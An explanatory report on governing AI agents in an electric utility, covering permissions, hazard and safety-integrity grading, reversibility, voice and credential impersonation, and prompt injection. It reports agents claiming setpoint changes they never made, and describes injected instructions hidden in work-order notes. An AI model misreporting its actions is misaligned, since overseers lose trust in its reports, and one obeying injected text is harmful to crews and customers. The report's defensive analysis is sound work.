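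An agent's own account of its work cannot replace independent records. In *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026), LLM agents adjusted a real air-handling plant that dries and cools air for a test chamber. In at least four of 14 runs, the agents reported setpoint changes they had not made. In one run, an agent reported five changes over more than three hours without issuing any commands. The researchers could tell because separate software recorded every command it received.

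With these limits in place, the utility's four actions might look like this. The figures are invented.

| | A: alarm summary | B: voltage setpoint | C: feeder switching | D: relay settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can change | A summary on the operator's screen | Voltage targets | Two named switches | A draft file |
| Limits | Cannot hide or delete alarms | 118 to 124 volts, half a volt per change | Approved steps, in order | No connection to any relay |
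| How often | Whenever alarms arrive | 100 changes a day across the city | Once per approved job | On request |
| How long | Continuous read access | One-hour credential, renewed automatically | 30 minutes | Until the engineer closes the task |
| Delegation | Read-only sub-agents | None | Read-only capacity check | None |
| Effective authority | Steers what operators look at first | Moves customers' voltage within the band | Can cut off thousands of customers if the approver misses an error | Can change a relay if an engineer loads a bad draft |

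For D, the agent's effective authority depends almost entirely on how well the protection engineer checks the draft.

### Do tight permissions make an agent useless?

An agent is useful because it can find its own way to a goal, but tight permissions take work to maintain and may block the best way. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* accepts part of this objection, arguing that useful agents need authority that can change.

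Joo and Kim's experiment offers some of the best evidence on the drawbacks of restricting an agent's authority. In each run, the agent could change only one setpoint. Software outside the agent checked every command against the permitted range, a maximum step size, hourly and cumulative limits, and a minimum wait between changes. It also checked whether a person had recently adjusted the plant. The agents were told the goal but not which setpoint they could change or what the limits were, so they had to learn these from refused commands.

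The software refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached it. Fifteen of the refused commands named a setpoint outside the agent's permissions, nine exceeded the cumulative limit and one was too large a step. The agents still brought the air to the target humidity or temperature range in 12 of 14 runs. Both failures were in the temperature task and began with an unusually warm chamber, so it's unclear whether the agents could have reached the target.

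This shows that an agent can do useful work within narrow limits. It doesn't show whether the limits made the agent less effective, because Joo and Kim chose goals that the permitted setpoint could achieve and ran no comparison without limits. Some refusals may have blocked sensible actions, since 11 of the 15 forbidden commands concerned the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's guidance recommends adjusting together with the supply-air setpoint.

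A utility can have engineers review a sample of refused commands and count how many would have been right. Surapani and colleagues note that security tests usually leave this number out, although a system that refuses everything would stop every attack. If many of the refused commands were sensible, engineers can add the missing setpoint to the permitted list and set limits for it.

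## How bad could a wrong action be, and could it be undone?

Limits on authority determine which switches an agent can move, but not how much harm follows when it moves the wrong one. Engineers had methods for grading that harm long before anyone connected a language model to a control room, but they designed those methods for equipment failures and mostly applied them to one device or function at a time. An AI system can also fail by making a bad choice, and it can make the same bad choice in many places.

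### Finding the hazards

A hazard study is a search for ways a process could depart from what it should do. In a common type, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team of engineers and operating staff goes through the process step by step with a list of guide words. Pepperl+Fuchs, which makes industrial sensors, includes "reverse", "other than", "early", "late" and "before" in its list. For each word, the team writes down what would happen, how bad it would be and what already prevents it.

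For feeder switching (C), the guide words turn up very different errors:

| Guide word | What goes wrong | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Other than | The agent closes a switch on a different line | Electrocutes a crew working there |
| Reverse | The agent moves customers from the lightly loaded feeder to the busy one | Overloads a cable |
| Before | The agent opens the old supply before closing the new one | Cuts off the whole group for a short time |
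| Late | The agent carries out a morning plan at the evening peak | Overloads the receiving feeder, so its breaker cuts off both groups |
| Early | The agent energises the repaired line before the crew has left | Electrocutes a crew member |

A credential limited to the two permitted switches would block the first error but not the last, in which the agent uses the right switches at the wrong time. The team grades C by its worst realistic outcome, so C counts as potentially fatal even though most of its errors would only cause an outage.

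### Safety integrity levels

When a hazard is serious enough, engineers add a safety function. On a gas pipeline, for example, a sensor, a small controller and a valve might shut off the flow if the pressure gets too high. The international standard IEC 61508 sets four safety integrity levels (SILs) for how dependable such a function has to be, with SIL 4 the strictest. The software company itemis points out that a SIL belongs to one safety function, not to the whole system, so calling an entire plant or AI system "SIL 2" makes little sense.

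Engineers choose the level by comparing how often harm would happen without the function to how often the company can tolerate it. Suppose a pipe would burst once in 10 years without protection, and the company can tolerate one burst in 5,000 years. The function must make bursts 500 times rarer, so it may fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which requires SIL 2. Where the frequencies are hard to estimate, engineers can use a risk graph, a chart that gives a SIL based on how severe the harm would be, how often people are exposed, whether they could get out of the way and how often the danger would arise.

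The standard sets one group of targets for functions needed no more than about once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for functions in frequent or continuous use.

| Level | Rarely needed: chance of failing when needed | Frequent or continuous use: one dangerous failure per |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 million to 10 million hours |
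| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 100 million to 1 billion hours |

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can confirm these figures by watching one device. Engineers calculate them from the failure rates of parts and from how often staff test the function. PR electronics, another equipment maker, explains that these proof tests look for hidden failures, and that the interval between tests enters the calculation. In the simplest version, a hidden failure stays undetected for half an interval on average:

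**Average chance of failing when needed ≈ hidden failures per year × years between tests ÷ 2**

If a device developed a hidden failure once in 100 years and staff tested it every six years, it would have a 3% chance of failing when needed, which is in the SIL 1 range. Testing the same device every year would lower that to 0.5%, or SIL 2. Utilities don't usually assign SILs to protection relays (D), but the same arithmetic applies to them.

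It works only for parts that fail at random, though. A wrong relay setting is there from the first day. Technicians who inject a test current and confirm that the relay responds at its programmed threshold will pass the relay, even though the threshold itself is wrong. Only comparing the setting with the engineering study would reveal the mistake.

### Why an AI system can't easily earn a SIL

According to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of railways, AI models usually aim for 80% to 99% accuracy, far short of what a safety integrity level (SIL) requires. The study gives this as a reason why railways don't yet use AI for tasks such as detecting obstacles on the track.

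Accuracy is measured per decision, but the continuous targets are set in dangerous failures per hour, so comparing them requires a conversion. The utility's agent makes 10,000 voltage adjustments (B) a year, or a little over one an hour. At 99% accuracy, it would make an error about every 88 hours. Even if only one error in ten were dangerous, the rate of dangerous failures would be over 100 times the SIL 1 limit.

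Better accuracy would narrow the gap but would not be enough, because software fails through mistakes that appear whenever the right conditions occur, rather than through wear, as a valve does. Khlaaf (2023) explains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that the established approach for ordinary software is to use more rigorous development methods for higher safety integrity levels (SILs). Khlaaf argues that this isn't enough for machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns, not what it learns. A team could follow every recommended step and still not know what its model will do.

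A practical way round this is to leave the AI system ungraded and put a non-AI safety function around it. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) cites international guidance from 2024 that covers such functions for AI-controlled equipment. For B, the function is simple software that rejects any target outside 118 to 124 volts. Engineers can test it on every value it might receive, which they could never do with the agent.

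The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, applies until the third edition is published. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition, and Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* page lists 13 November 2026 as the close of voting.

### Grading by megawatts

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory rules for the bulk electric system, which is roughly the power plants and the lines that run at 100,000 volts or more. Its standard CIP-002 rates the computer systems connected to this equipment as high, medium or low impact, based on the harm they could do if compromised. Systems with higher ratings must meet stricter security rules.

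| Rating | Examples of what the computer systems serve |
|---|---|
| High | Control centres that oversee a whole region's reliability, or that balance supply and demand for at least 3,000 MW of generation |
| Medium | Power plants of 1,500 MW or more at one site; lines and substations at 500,000 volts or more; automatic systems that can disconnect 300 MW or more of customers |
| Low | The other plants, substations and control centres that the standard covers |

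For scale, 300 MW is about the average demand of 250,000 American homes. At a large plant, the medium rating applies only to shared systems that could affect at least 1,500 MW within 15 minutes.

The version in force is CIP-002-5.1a. Its successor, NERC's *CIP-002-8*, takes effect on 1 July 2028, according to the *CMEP August 2026 Update Letter* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce the rules. The new version keeps the same megawatt thresholds but changes the test for control centres that run transmission lines. The current version rates every transmission operator's control centre at least medium. The new one assigns points to each line, such as 250 for a line between 100,000 and 199,000 volts, and in most cases requires a medium rating when the total exceeds 6,000.

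That threshold is partly a convention. The US energy regulator approved the new version in March 2026, and its order (FERC, 2026) cites a field test of 22 companies, some above 6,000 points and some below. The simulated power flows didn't show an effect on the bulk grid serious enough to merit a medium rating for any of them. A control centre that scores 6,100 is therefore not necessarily much more dangerous than one that scores 5,900.

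The ratings would also be little help to the invented utility. For a company that only distributes power, the standard covers a short list of equipment, including large load-shedding systems and relays that protect transmission lines, but not ordinary city feeders. An agent could black out a hospital or kill a member of a repair crew through equipment with no NERC rating. NERC grades harm to the bulk grid, so a local utility needs its own scale for harm to people.

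### Errors that spread and errors that repeat

Grading one device at a time works when the harm stays near the device, but in a power grid it may spread. When an overloaded line disconnects, its power moves to neighbouring lines, which may then overload and disconnect as well. *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* (2026) reports that the Iberian blackout of April 2025 removed about 15,000 MW of generation within five seconds and affected over 50 million people. The lost generation was about ten times NERC's threshold for a medium-impact plant. The paper calls the failure structural rather than algorithmic, so the blackout is evidence of how grids fail but doesn't show how AI affects them.

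The damage can also spread beyond the grid. Sharma and Pursiainen describe electricity and telecommunications as the sectors through which a failure most readily spreads to others. A feeder error that cuts power to a mobile phone mast could prevent the utility from reaching the crew it needs to fix the error.

The risk of the same error affecting many devices is harder to see on a list of devices, because each one looks harmless on its own. A home car charger draws about 7 kW, and nobody would call it critical infrastructure, but a faulty update that switched on 43,000 of them at once would add about 300 MW of demand. Similarly, ten 1,400 MW power plants would each fall below NERC's threshold for a single site, but one error could affect all ten if they used the same AI model from the same vendor.

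RAND modelled one bitterly cold week in Europe with this kind of shared software, using AI to adjust the heating and cooling of commercial and industrial buildings. It found that the AI more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. The benefit comes from many buildings responding together, which would also cause harm if the model were wrong about the weather.

B has a milder version of this problem. Suppose the city uses 500 MW and demand rises by 0.8% for every 1% rise in voltage. If the agent raised every target from 118 to 124 volts on a hot evening, demand would rise by about 20 MW, even though each target stayed within its permitted band. It therefore makes sense to grade together everything that one mistake could change before anyone stopped it. The daily cap on B's changes reduces that amount, as does updating a few devices first.

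### RAND's simulations

RAND has also tried to model what happens as more companies on the same grid adopt AI. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, adapted a game-theory model with two kinds of company. Generators choose how much power to produce, and aggregators choose how much customer demand to take on. Each company tries to raise its own payoff, and all of them lose heavily if supply and demand don't match. The grid's overall performance is:

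**Performance = aggregators' benefits − generators' costs − λ × size of the mismatch**

λ is a number large enough to make the companies care about the mismatch. At each step, the simulation picks one company at random to choose a new level of output or demand, unless a network fault has cut it off. The company is more likely to choose options with better payoffs, but a bad choice always remains possible.

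Companies with AI could choose any level, while those without it could choose only levels near their current one, on the assumption that people can't evaluate distant options well. Tapia and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each setting, with 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 AI adopters of each kind.

With one adopter of each kind, performance climbed slowly towards its maximum, near zero on the model's scale. With a few more, it got there faster and stayed fairly stable. With larger numbers, it climbed fastest, but more and more runs then dropped towards a much worse state, at around −4.5 million. The paper is unclear about how many adopters it takes for these drops to begin, because its text describes six of each kind as fairly stable but cites the graph for three.

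The drops happened because a company with AI occasionally made a bad choice, which could be huge, and the next company to move often could not make up for it. When companies without AI chose badly, they could move only a little, and others easily compensated.

Tapia and colleagues then limited the AI companies to small moves as well. Performance stabilized, but at about −970,000, well below the average of roughly −15,000 with few adopters. The researchers suggest that a somewhat wider limit might improve performance. They also gave AI companies three other advantages, one at a time: faster decisions, more reliable communications and a better chance of picking the best option. None of these caused the decline in performance.

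These results are weaker evidence about AI than they first appear, because "AI" in this experiment means only that a company can choose from the full range of options. In the starting version of the model, every company had the full range and none had AI, yet some runs fell to the same bad state and never recovered. Tapia and colleagues also could not reproduce the original model's results exactly. RAND's article for general readers overstates the model's realism by describing simulations of "a working power grid", since the model has no voltages, relays or control rooms.

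The result about large moves is still useful because it doesn't depend on who makes them. It's a reason to limit how far an agent can move a setting in one step, as the half-volt limit on B does, even if the agent is usually right. It also suggests that a successful trial with one agent is weak evidence about a grid with twenty agents.

### Undoing a command and undoing its effects

Many control-room commands are easy to reverse, but reversing one only returns the equipment to its old position, without undoing the effects. An operator who opens a breaker by mistake can close it again in seconds, but people may have been hurt in the meantime.

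The 2007 Aurora test at Idaho National Laboratory showed that a series of reversible commands can destroy equipment. Researchers connected a large diesel generator to a power grid and used remote commands to open and close its circuit breaker. A generator must turn in step with the grid. Each time the breaker opened, the generator drifted out of step, and each time it closed, the grid forced the generator back into step. After several rounds, the generator was shaking, smoking and wrecked. One more command could have reversed any single breaker operation, but the damage came from the sequence and its timing. A utility that graded only single commands would therefore have rated every step as harmless.

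In the December 2015 attack on Ukrainian power companies, the blackout was quicker to reverse than the damage to equipment. Attackers took over control-room computers and opened breakers at dozens of substations, cutting power to more than 200,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored supply within hours. But the attackers had also corrupted the software in devices that connected the substations to the control rooms. Those devices took far longer to replace, and in the meantime staff had to run parts of the network by hand.

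Power came back quickly because Ukraine's power companies had people who could operate the substations manually. The same commands would have caused a much longer blackout at a utility without such people, or without spare parts. Reversibility therefore has to be reassessed when staffing or equipment changes. After using AI to run its switching for five years, a utility may have fewer people who can do the job without it.

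### Four classes of reversibility

Srivastava's R-BED proposal from November 2026 gives each action an AI agent can take one of four classes:

- **R0:** the action has no external effect.
- **R1:** the action can be reversed automatically.
- **R2:** reversing it takes effort or compensation.
- **R3:** it is irreversible.

An organisation then sets the lowest class at which a person must approve the action. For example, it might let an agent carry out R0 and R1 actions by itself and require approval for R2 and R3. Srivastava presents the classes as a proposal, and nobody has yet tested whether they lead to better decisions.

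The classes are simple enough to use, but the class an action gets depends on whether the person assigning it looks at the command or its effects. Changing a relay setting looks like R1 or R2, since an engineer can reload the old file in minutes. But if the wrong setting leaves a damaged line live and someone touches it, the effect is R3. It is safer to classify an action by the worst effect it could realistically have before anyone corrects it. Aurora is a reason to classify common sequences as well as single actions.

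The classes also leave out the time and resources a reversal takes. R2 covers both a ten-minute switching job and a burnt-out transformer that takes a year to replace. A utility could fix this by recording how long each reversal would take and what it would need, such as a crew, a spare part or a working communications link.

### Would anyone notice in time?

Whether an error does lasting harm often depends on how quickly people or software can detect and correct it. Even an action with terrible potential effects may be acceptable if they can do so before harm begins, but if they can't, being able to reverse the action quickly helps little.

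**Time to notice + time to correct < time until harm begins**

Whether C passes this test depends on the error. If the agent overloads a cable, the cable may take an hour to overheat, while load readings reach the control room within a minute. If the agent energises a line that someone is holding, there is no time to intervene. Faster monitoring helps only with the first error, but a physical lock on the switch could prevent the second.

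Srivastava calculates the share of failures stopped before they do harm by multiplying three probabilities: that someone detects the failure, that they act in time once they have detected it, and that their action contains it. A utility that detected 95% of bad switching operations, acted in time on 20% of those and contained 90% of the ones it acted on would stop only about 17% of the failures. Perfect detection would raise that to 18%, whereas doubling the chance of acting in time would raise it to 34%. A utility in this position should spend its money on faster response rather than better detection.

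Treating that as a 17% reduction in harm assumes, among other things, that detection catches harmful and harmless failures equally well. If alarms mostly catch the harmless ones, the calculation makes the utility look safer than it is.

R-BED also bases how closely an action is monitored on whether detection is faster than the harm. If the possible harm is serious and detection might be slower, the action goes into the strictest of four tiers. Detection of unknown speed is treated as too slow. Srivastava's example for this tier has daily checks of the warning signs, a weekly human review, monthly tests of the safeguards and permission that expires after 90 days. These intervals don't come from data. An action with severe or irreversible effects never drops below the second tier, however good its safeguards are.

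Relay settings show why catching an error before it causes harm matters more than being able to reverse it easily. Suppose a wrong setting would cause harm only during a certain kind of fault, which the line has about once every two and a half years. The chance that such a fault occurs before the setting is checked is about 33% if engineers check new settings at an annual review, but under 1% if a second engineer checks each one within a week. Reloading the correct setting takes a few minutes in either case.

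### When doing nothing is the error

All of this could encourage a utility to make its agent do nothing when in doubt, but in some situations inaction is the choice that can't be undone. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that AI systems in infrastructure can fail by not acting when they should, as well as by acting wrongly.

The clearest example is load shedding, deliberately disconnecting some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. If demand exceeds supply, the grid's frequency falls. Generators start to disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse and can lead to a total blackout. Restarting the grid after a blackout is slow because most power plants need outside electricity to start. Customers disconnected early enough to prevent a blackout may get their power back within the hour.

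Suppose an operator can disconnect 50 MW of customers for half an hour, which would lose 25 megawatt-hours of supply. If the operator does nothing, there is a 10% chance of a collapse that cuts off 500 MW for ten hours, or 5,000 megawatt-hours. The expected loss from waiting is 500 megawatt-hours, 20 times the loss from acting. Disconnecting customers would be the better choice even if the chance of collapse were only 1%.

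Load shedding can itself do permanent harm, for instance to someone who depends on a ventilator at home, so the choice of which customers to disconnect needs care. People can make most of that choice in advance. The large automatic systems in NERC's medium category disconnect customers without waiting for a control-room operator, because frequency can collapse before an operator could act.

If nobody replies to an approval request, the action doesn't happen, and the utility has in effect chosen inaction without anyone weighing it. For each action, a hazard study should therefore cover the consequences of the agent taking it wrongly and of failing to take it. If waiting is more dangerous than a wrong action, the utility needs a default such as an automatic safe state.

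### Grading the four actions

Applied to the invented utility, these questions give the following grades. The classes follow Srivastava's definitions but count effects as well as commands.

| | A: alarm summary | B: voltage setpoint | C: feeder switching | D: relay settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst realistic harm | A live wire stays in the street while the crew goes elsewhere | Every target in the city rises at once on a hot evening | The agent energises a line that a crew is repairing | A damaged line stays live and injures someone or starts a fire |
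| Undoing the command | Seconds | Minutes, automatically | Minutes, or hours if a crew must drive out | Minutes |
| Undoing the effects | The lost time is gone | Mostly automatic | Power returns, but an injury may be permanent | Impossible once the line has done harm |
| Would anyone notice first? | Often, since the original alarms stay on the screen | Usually, from voltage readings | An overload, yes; a crew on the line, no | Probably not without an independent check |
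| Harm from not acting | The operator must sort hundreds of alarms alone | Voltage may drift out of its band | An outage lasts longer | An outdated setting stays in place |
| Class | R0, or R2 if operators act on it unchecked | R1 | R3, or R2 if the line is proven clear | R3 |

The grade for C depends on a safeguard outside the AI system. The utility could require the crew to report that it has left and to remove a physical lock from the switch before the agent can operate it. The worst realistic harm would then be an outage or a damaged cable, and C would move from R3 to R2. If the agent could mark the crew as clear by editing a work record, C would stay at R3.

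D has no equivalent lock, because the danger is a wrong number that looks normal. A second engineer could lower the risk by working out the setting independently, without first seeing the agent's draft, and comparing the two before anyone loads it.

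## How can people and AI systems be impersonated, and what prevents it?

Grading actions by harm assumes that each request comes from whoever appears to have sent it. An attacker can break that assumption by imitating a person's voice or using an AI agent's stolen credentials. An attacker can also hide instructions in a document that the agent reads, without impersonating anyone. These attacks need separate defences, since a login that resists theft won't stop an agent from obeying instructions hidden in a genuine work order.

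### Cloned voices

Grid dispatchers give many switching orders by telephone, and the recipient usually repeats the order back. This catches a misheard switch number but doesn't establish who is calling. Recognizing the caller's voice used to serve as an informal identity check. Software can now clone a person's voice from a short recording, and ITPro's *Deepfake voice calls are taking off, here's what to do* cites research by the security company McAfee in which three seconds of audio gave an 85% match. Some tools convert an attacker's speech live, so the attacker can answer questions in the cloned voice.

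Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, tested how well people can tell fake voices from real ones. In an online game, 1,768 people judged whether English clips were real or fake; about half were fake. They recognised 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same share as in a similar test in 2021, but accepted only 64.1% of the real voices as real, down from 72.7%. Fakes made with commercial voice services, which are easy to obtain, were the hardest to detect, and listeners caught 61.3% of them. Accuracy improved slightly with practice, from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% among people who had played more than 15.

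In a Queen Mary University of London study, listeners could barely tell cloned voices from real ones, labelling 58% of clones and 62% of real voices as human, according to Live Science's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices*. Listeners may do even worse in realistic situations. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) played 16 scam-style recordings to 22 people, who were right only 37.5% of the time, though that is a very small sample.

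*I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026) argues that tests without everyday context overestimate people's ability to detect fake voices. Someone playing a listening game expects fakes, but a control-room operator on a night shift expects to hear the shift supervisor. Knowing the supervisor well might help the operator notice an odd phrase, or it might make a good imitation of the voice more convincing. Müller and Choong did not test listeners on their colleagues' voices.

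Software did better in their test. Their own detector was right 94.5% of the time, although this fell to 83.7% for the type of voice generator that dominates open-source software. An outside test would be stronger evidence, partly because Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices. Müller and Choong also warn that detectors often fail on generators that are new to them.

Even a detector that is 94.5% accurate is not reliable enough to decide which calls to refuse. Suppose one in 1,000 calls to a control room is fake, and the detector is equally accurate on real and fake voices. In 1,000 calls, it would flag about 55 genuine callers and, most likely, the one impostor, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. Hanging up on every flagged caller would block many colleagues, possibly during a storm. An alarm is a good reason to confirm the request over another channel,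 but a call that passes still needs the same check if the caller requests something dangerous.

The best-known losses involve payments. In 2024, an employee of the engineering group Arup in Hong Kong made 15 transfers totalling £20 million after a video call with faked senior colleagues. In 2026, the Italian private bank Fideuram reportedly lost $108 million. ITPro reports that the attackers sent a WhatsApp message in the chief executive's name, then made a call imitating a lawyer's voice. The call seemed to confirm the message, but the attackers controlled both.

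Staff stop some impersonation attempts. In 2024, an employee of LastPass, a password software company, reported calls, texts and a voicemail from a fake chief executive. NCC-CSIRT (2026), the security team of Nigeria's telecoms regulator, reports that employees at the drug company Bayer caught a fake-voice attack aimed at a senior executive.

There is less public evidence from the power industry. *Testimony of Michael Ball* (Ball, 2025) describes North Korean workers who use deepfakes and invented identities to get remote technical jobs, often with administrator access. Ball heads E-ISAC, the electricity industry's centre for sharing threat information, and its members have received such applications. *PJM Security Update* (Mossholder, 2026) lists deepfakes among the threats that the grid operator PJM monitors.

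Neither source describes anyone using a cloned voice to order a control room to move equipment. NERC's *2025 Emerging Security Risks Survey Supplemental Information* (2025) sets out dozens of hypothetical attacks on the grid, none of which uses a cloned voice. In November 2025, more than 370 organisations took part in GridEx VIII, North America's largest grid security exercise (American Public Power Association, 2025). RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) mentions a sporting event, drones and military threats in the scenario, but public summaries don't make clear whether players also had to deal with a cloned voice.

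The lack of a public case in these sources is weak evidence that none has happened, because E-ISAC's members report incidents voluntarily and can do so anonymously. However, Ball told Congress that no cyberattack had yet cut off power to customers in North America.

The Center for Internet Security's *Vishing*, a 2026 report on phone-based deception, finds that attackers haven't yet used voice cloning widely. More often they call a help desk, pose as an employee and ask it to reset a password or move the employee's login to a new phone. Everything they then do through that login looks like the employee's own work. If a control-room operator can approve feeder switching (C), a request to reset that operator's login should be checked as carefully as the switching itself.

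The Center recommends logins based on the FIDO2 standard. The employee's device proves that it holds a secret key without revealing the key, so the employee has no code to read out to a caller. But in July 2026 the login company Okta documented attackers who called people and persuaded them to register a key that the attackers controlled. Even the strongest login can't make up for a careless process for adding new devices, and the same problem arises with AI agents.

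### How an AI agent proves its identity

An AI agent also identifies itself with secret keys, and anyone who copies a key can pose as the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can steal keys when organisations leave them unchanged, share them between agents or protect them poorly. In one of NERC's hypothetical scenarios, a programmer accidentally posts keys on a public website, and an attacker uses them to shut down a 50 MW battery. The logs may look normal, as in the Directorate's purchasing scenario.

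The Directorate and its partner agencies recommend several protections. For C, a utility could combine them like this:

1. The utility gives the agent its own pair of linked keys. The agent uses the private key to produce digital signatures and never shares it. Anyone with the public key can check a signature but can't create one.
2. An administrator enters the public key in a registry, along with the agent's role and permitted actions. The switching system refuses any key that isn't there. Staff regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running, so that they can investigate unknown agents and remove old entries.
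3. When the agent connects to the switching system, each proves its identity to the other. This mutual authentication also prevents an attacker's computer from posing as the switching system and feeding the agent false replies.
4. The agent signs a command that names the switch, the operation and the approved job. If someone changes switch 14 to switch 41 on the way, the signature no longer matches.
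5. The signed command includes a serial number and an expiry time. The switching system rejects numbers it has already received and commands that arrive too late. An attacker therefore can't record tonight's command and send it again tomorrow, when a crew is on the line.
6. Before accepting the command, the switching system asks for proof of the software the agent is running. A security chip in the agent's computer records a fingerprint of the program as it loads, then signs the fingerprint together with a fresh random number from the switching system. If the fingerprint isn't on the approved list, the command fails. This is attestation.

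The Directorate's guidance recommends mutual authentication through TLS, a common protocol, to ensure non-repudiation, meaning that a sender can't later deny having sent something. TLS alone doesn't provide that, because it protects the connection while it is open but leaves no signed record of each command. After an accident, investigators would need the signed commands from step 4 to establish which agent ordered what.

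The expiry time depends on an accurate clock. If an attacker set the switching system's clock back an hour, an old command could look current. NERC describes a related scenario in which false GPS times mislead grid software and trigger unnecessary automatic actions. Serial numbers still work when the clock is wrong, so it is good to use them alongside expiry times.

Keeping the private key inside the security chip prevents a thief from copying it. But someone who takes over the agent's computer can still get the chip to sign commands until the utility notices. Attestation helps if the takeover changed the software that the chip measured, but not if the approved software was already malicious, as in a NERC scenario where attackers hide their code in a vendor's signed update. And if the language model runs in a vendor's data centre, the utility's chip can't verify which model is answering.

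The registry becomes a target, because anyone who can add a key can create a trusted agent. Two people should have to approve each new entry for an agent that can switch feeders. The registry should also cover the tools agents use. The Directorate warns of attackers who publish malicious tools and agents under names that resemble legitimate ones.

### Instructions hidden in text

Prompt injection can work even when every identity check succeeds. Suppose a contractor's work order asks the utility to move customers off a feeder, but the notes also include an instruction for the agent to close a different switch. If the agent obeys, it signs the command with its own key, using approved software and an authenticated connection. The checks show that the command came from the agent, but not that the contractor had the right to order it.

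Signing the work order wouldn't prevent this. A signature from the work-order system proves that the system issued the file and that nobody has changed it since. It covers the whole file, including the contractor's notes, so the hidden sentence would have a valid signature too.

A language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, without the firm boundary that conventional software can put between them. When a customer types a name into a web form, for example, a well-built program passes it to the database as a value, and the database won't run it as a command whatever it contains. The Directorate recommends a clear hierarchy of instructions, so that the utility's rules outrank anything in a document. But the model follows that hierarchy only because it was trained to, and an unusual text may still get round it.

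Filters can catch some malicious text, and the Directorate recommends them, though it describes input controls in general as a partial remedy. If a filter had an independent 99% chance of blocking each malicious text, an attacker who sent 100 different texts would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Real attackers can do better by learning from the texts that fail.

A stricter design divides the work between two models. The first reads the work order but has no tools, and can only fill in a form with fields such as the feeder, the switch numbers and the start time. Ordinary software compares the form with the approved job. The second model plans the switching from the form and never sees the work order, so an instruction hidden in the original text cannot directly reach the model that can act. The hidden text might still trick the first model into entering the wrong switch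 number, so the comparison with the approved job is still needed. Adding a "comments" field to the form would again let hidden instructions pass to the second model.

An agent that summarises emails and alarms (A) shouldn't carry its notes into a switching job, because text it read while it had no dangerous permissions could influence it once it has them. The Directorate recommends separate agents for different functions, with strict controls on what they pass to each other.

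Complete separation is impossible, because an agent is useful only if what it reads affects what it does. If an agent reads a field report of a tree fallen on a line, it should change its plan. An attacker could send a false report that contains no instructions, and a filter that screens for instructions would not catch it.

False readings work the same way. OT-ISAC's *Energy Sector Threat Advisory*, from an information-sharing group for companies with operational technology, cites an April 2026 US government warning that attackers linked to Iran broke into internet-connected industrial controllers and manipulated the data on operators' screens. An agent reading the same data would also have been misled, even if every instruction it received was genuine.

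A utility should therefore assume that some malicious text will influence the agent, and limit the damage with permission checks outside the model. The Directorate also suggests using a secondary agent to check new tasks against policy. It would be safer to show the secondary agent only the proposed command and the approved job, since text that influences one language model could easily influence another.

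### Equipment that can't check a signature

Signatures protect equipment only if a device somewhere on the route can verify them. NERC's survey describes DNP3, a protocol widely used to control grid equipment, as lacking security protections. In one NERC scenario, an attacker gets between the control room and the field devices, intercepts valid signals and sends malicious commands. A field controller that can't check signatures will accept a forged command in the right format. In another scenario, a company uses a converter to connect old equipment to a modern network, and an attacker uses that connection to alter relay settings (D).

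The usual remedy is to install a newer gateway in front of the old device. The gateway verifies the signature and the serial number, then passes a plain command to the device. This can protect the device for years without replacing it, but anyone who reaches the wiring behind the gateway can bypass the check. The gateway should therefore be in the same locked cabinet as the device, not connected to it by a radio link.

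Equipment that can verify signatures may rely on ageing cryptography. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the owners of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers.

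The next day, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. He declined to name the algorithms, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. A utility can't tell from these statements whether its devices are affected. Experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that they had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they still advised businesses to move quickly.

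The danger to authentication lies in the future, because a forged command works only if the device still accepts the old algorithm when the command arrives. Encrypted messages are already at risk, since an attacker can store them today and read them once the encryption is broken. ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* reports that the NCSC wants organisations to move their highest-priority systems to post-quantum cryptography by 2031 and all systems by 2035. Power equipment may well accept old algorithms for longer, since a relay installed in 2026 and kept for 20 years would still be running in 2046, 11 years after the NCSC's final date.

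Updates to a device's built-in software are especially exposed. Many devices check a signature before they install an update. If attackers could forge that signature, they could install their own software. The utility could then no longer trust that route to repair the damage and would have to send technicians to each site. The new signature algorithm therefore has to be in place before the old one fails.

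Some old communication lines are also too slow for post-quantum signatures. A common signature today takes 64 bytes, while the smallest version of ML-DSA, a post-quantum standard, takes 2,420. At 9,600 bits per second, sending it takes about two seconds instead of a twentieth of a second. That delay is acceptable for switching a feeder, but far too long for relays that must coordinate during a fault.

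On such lines, both ends can share a secret key and use it to produce short authentication codes, which quantum computers threaten much less. But either end could have created a given code, so the code can't settle a dispute about who sent a command.

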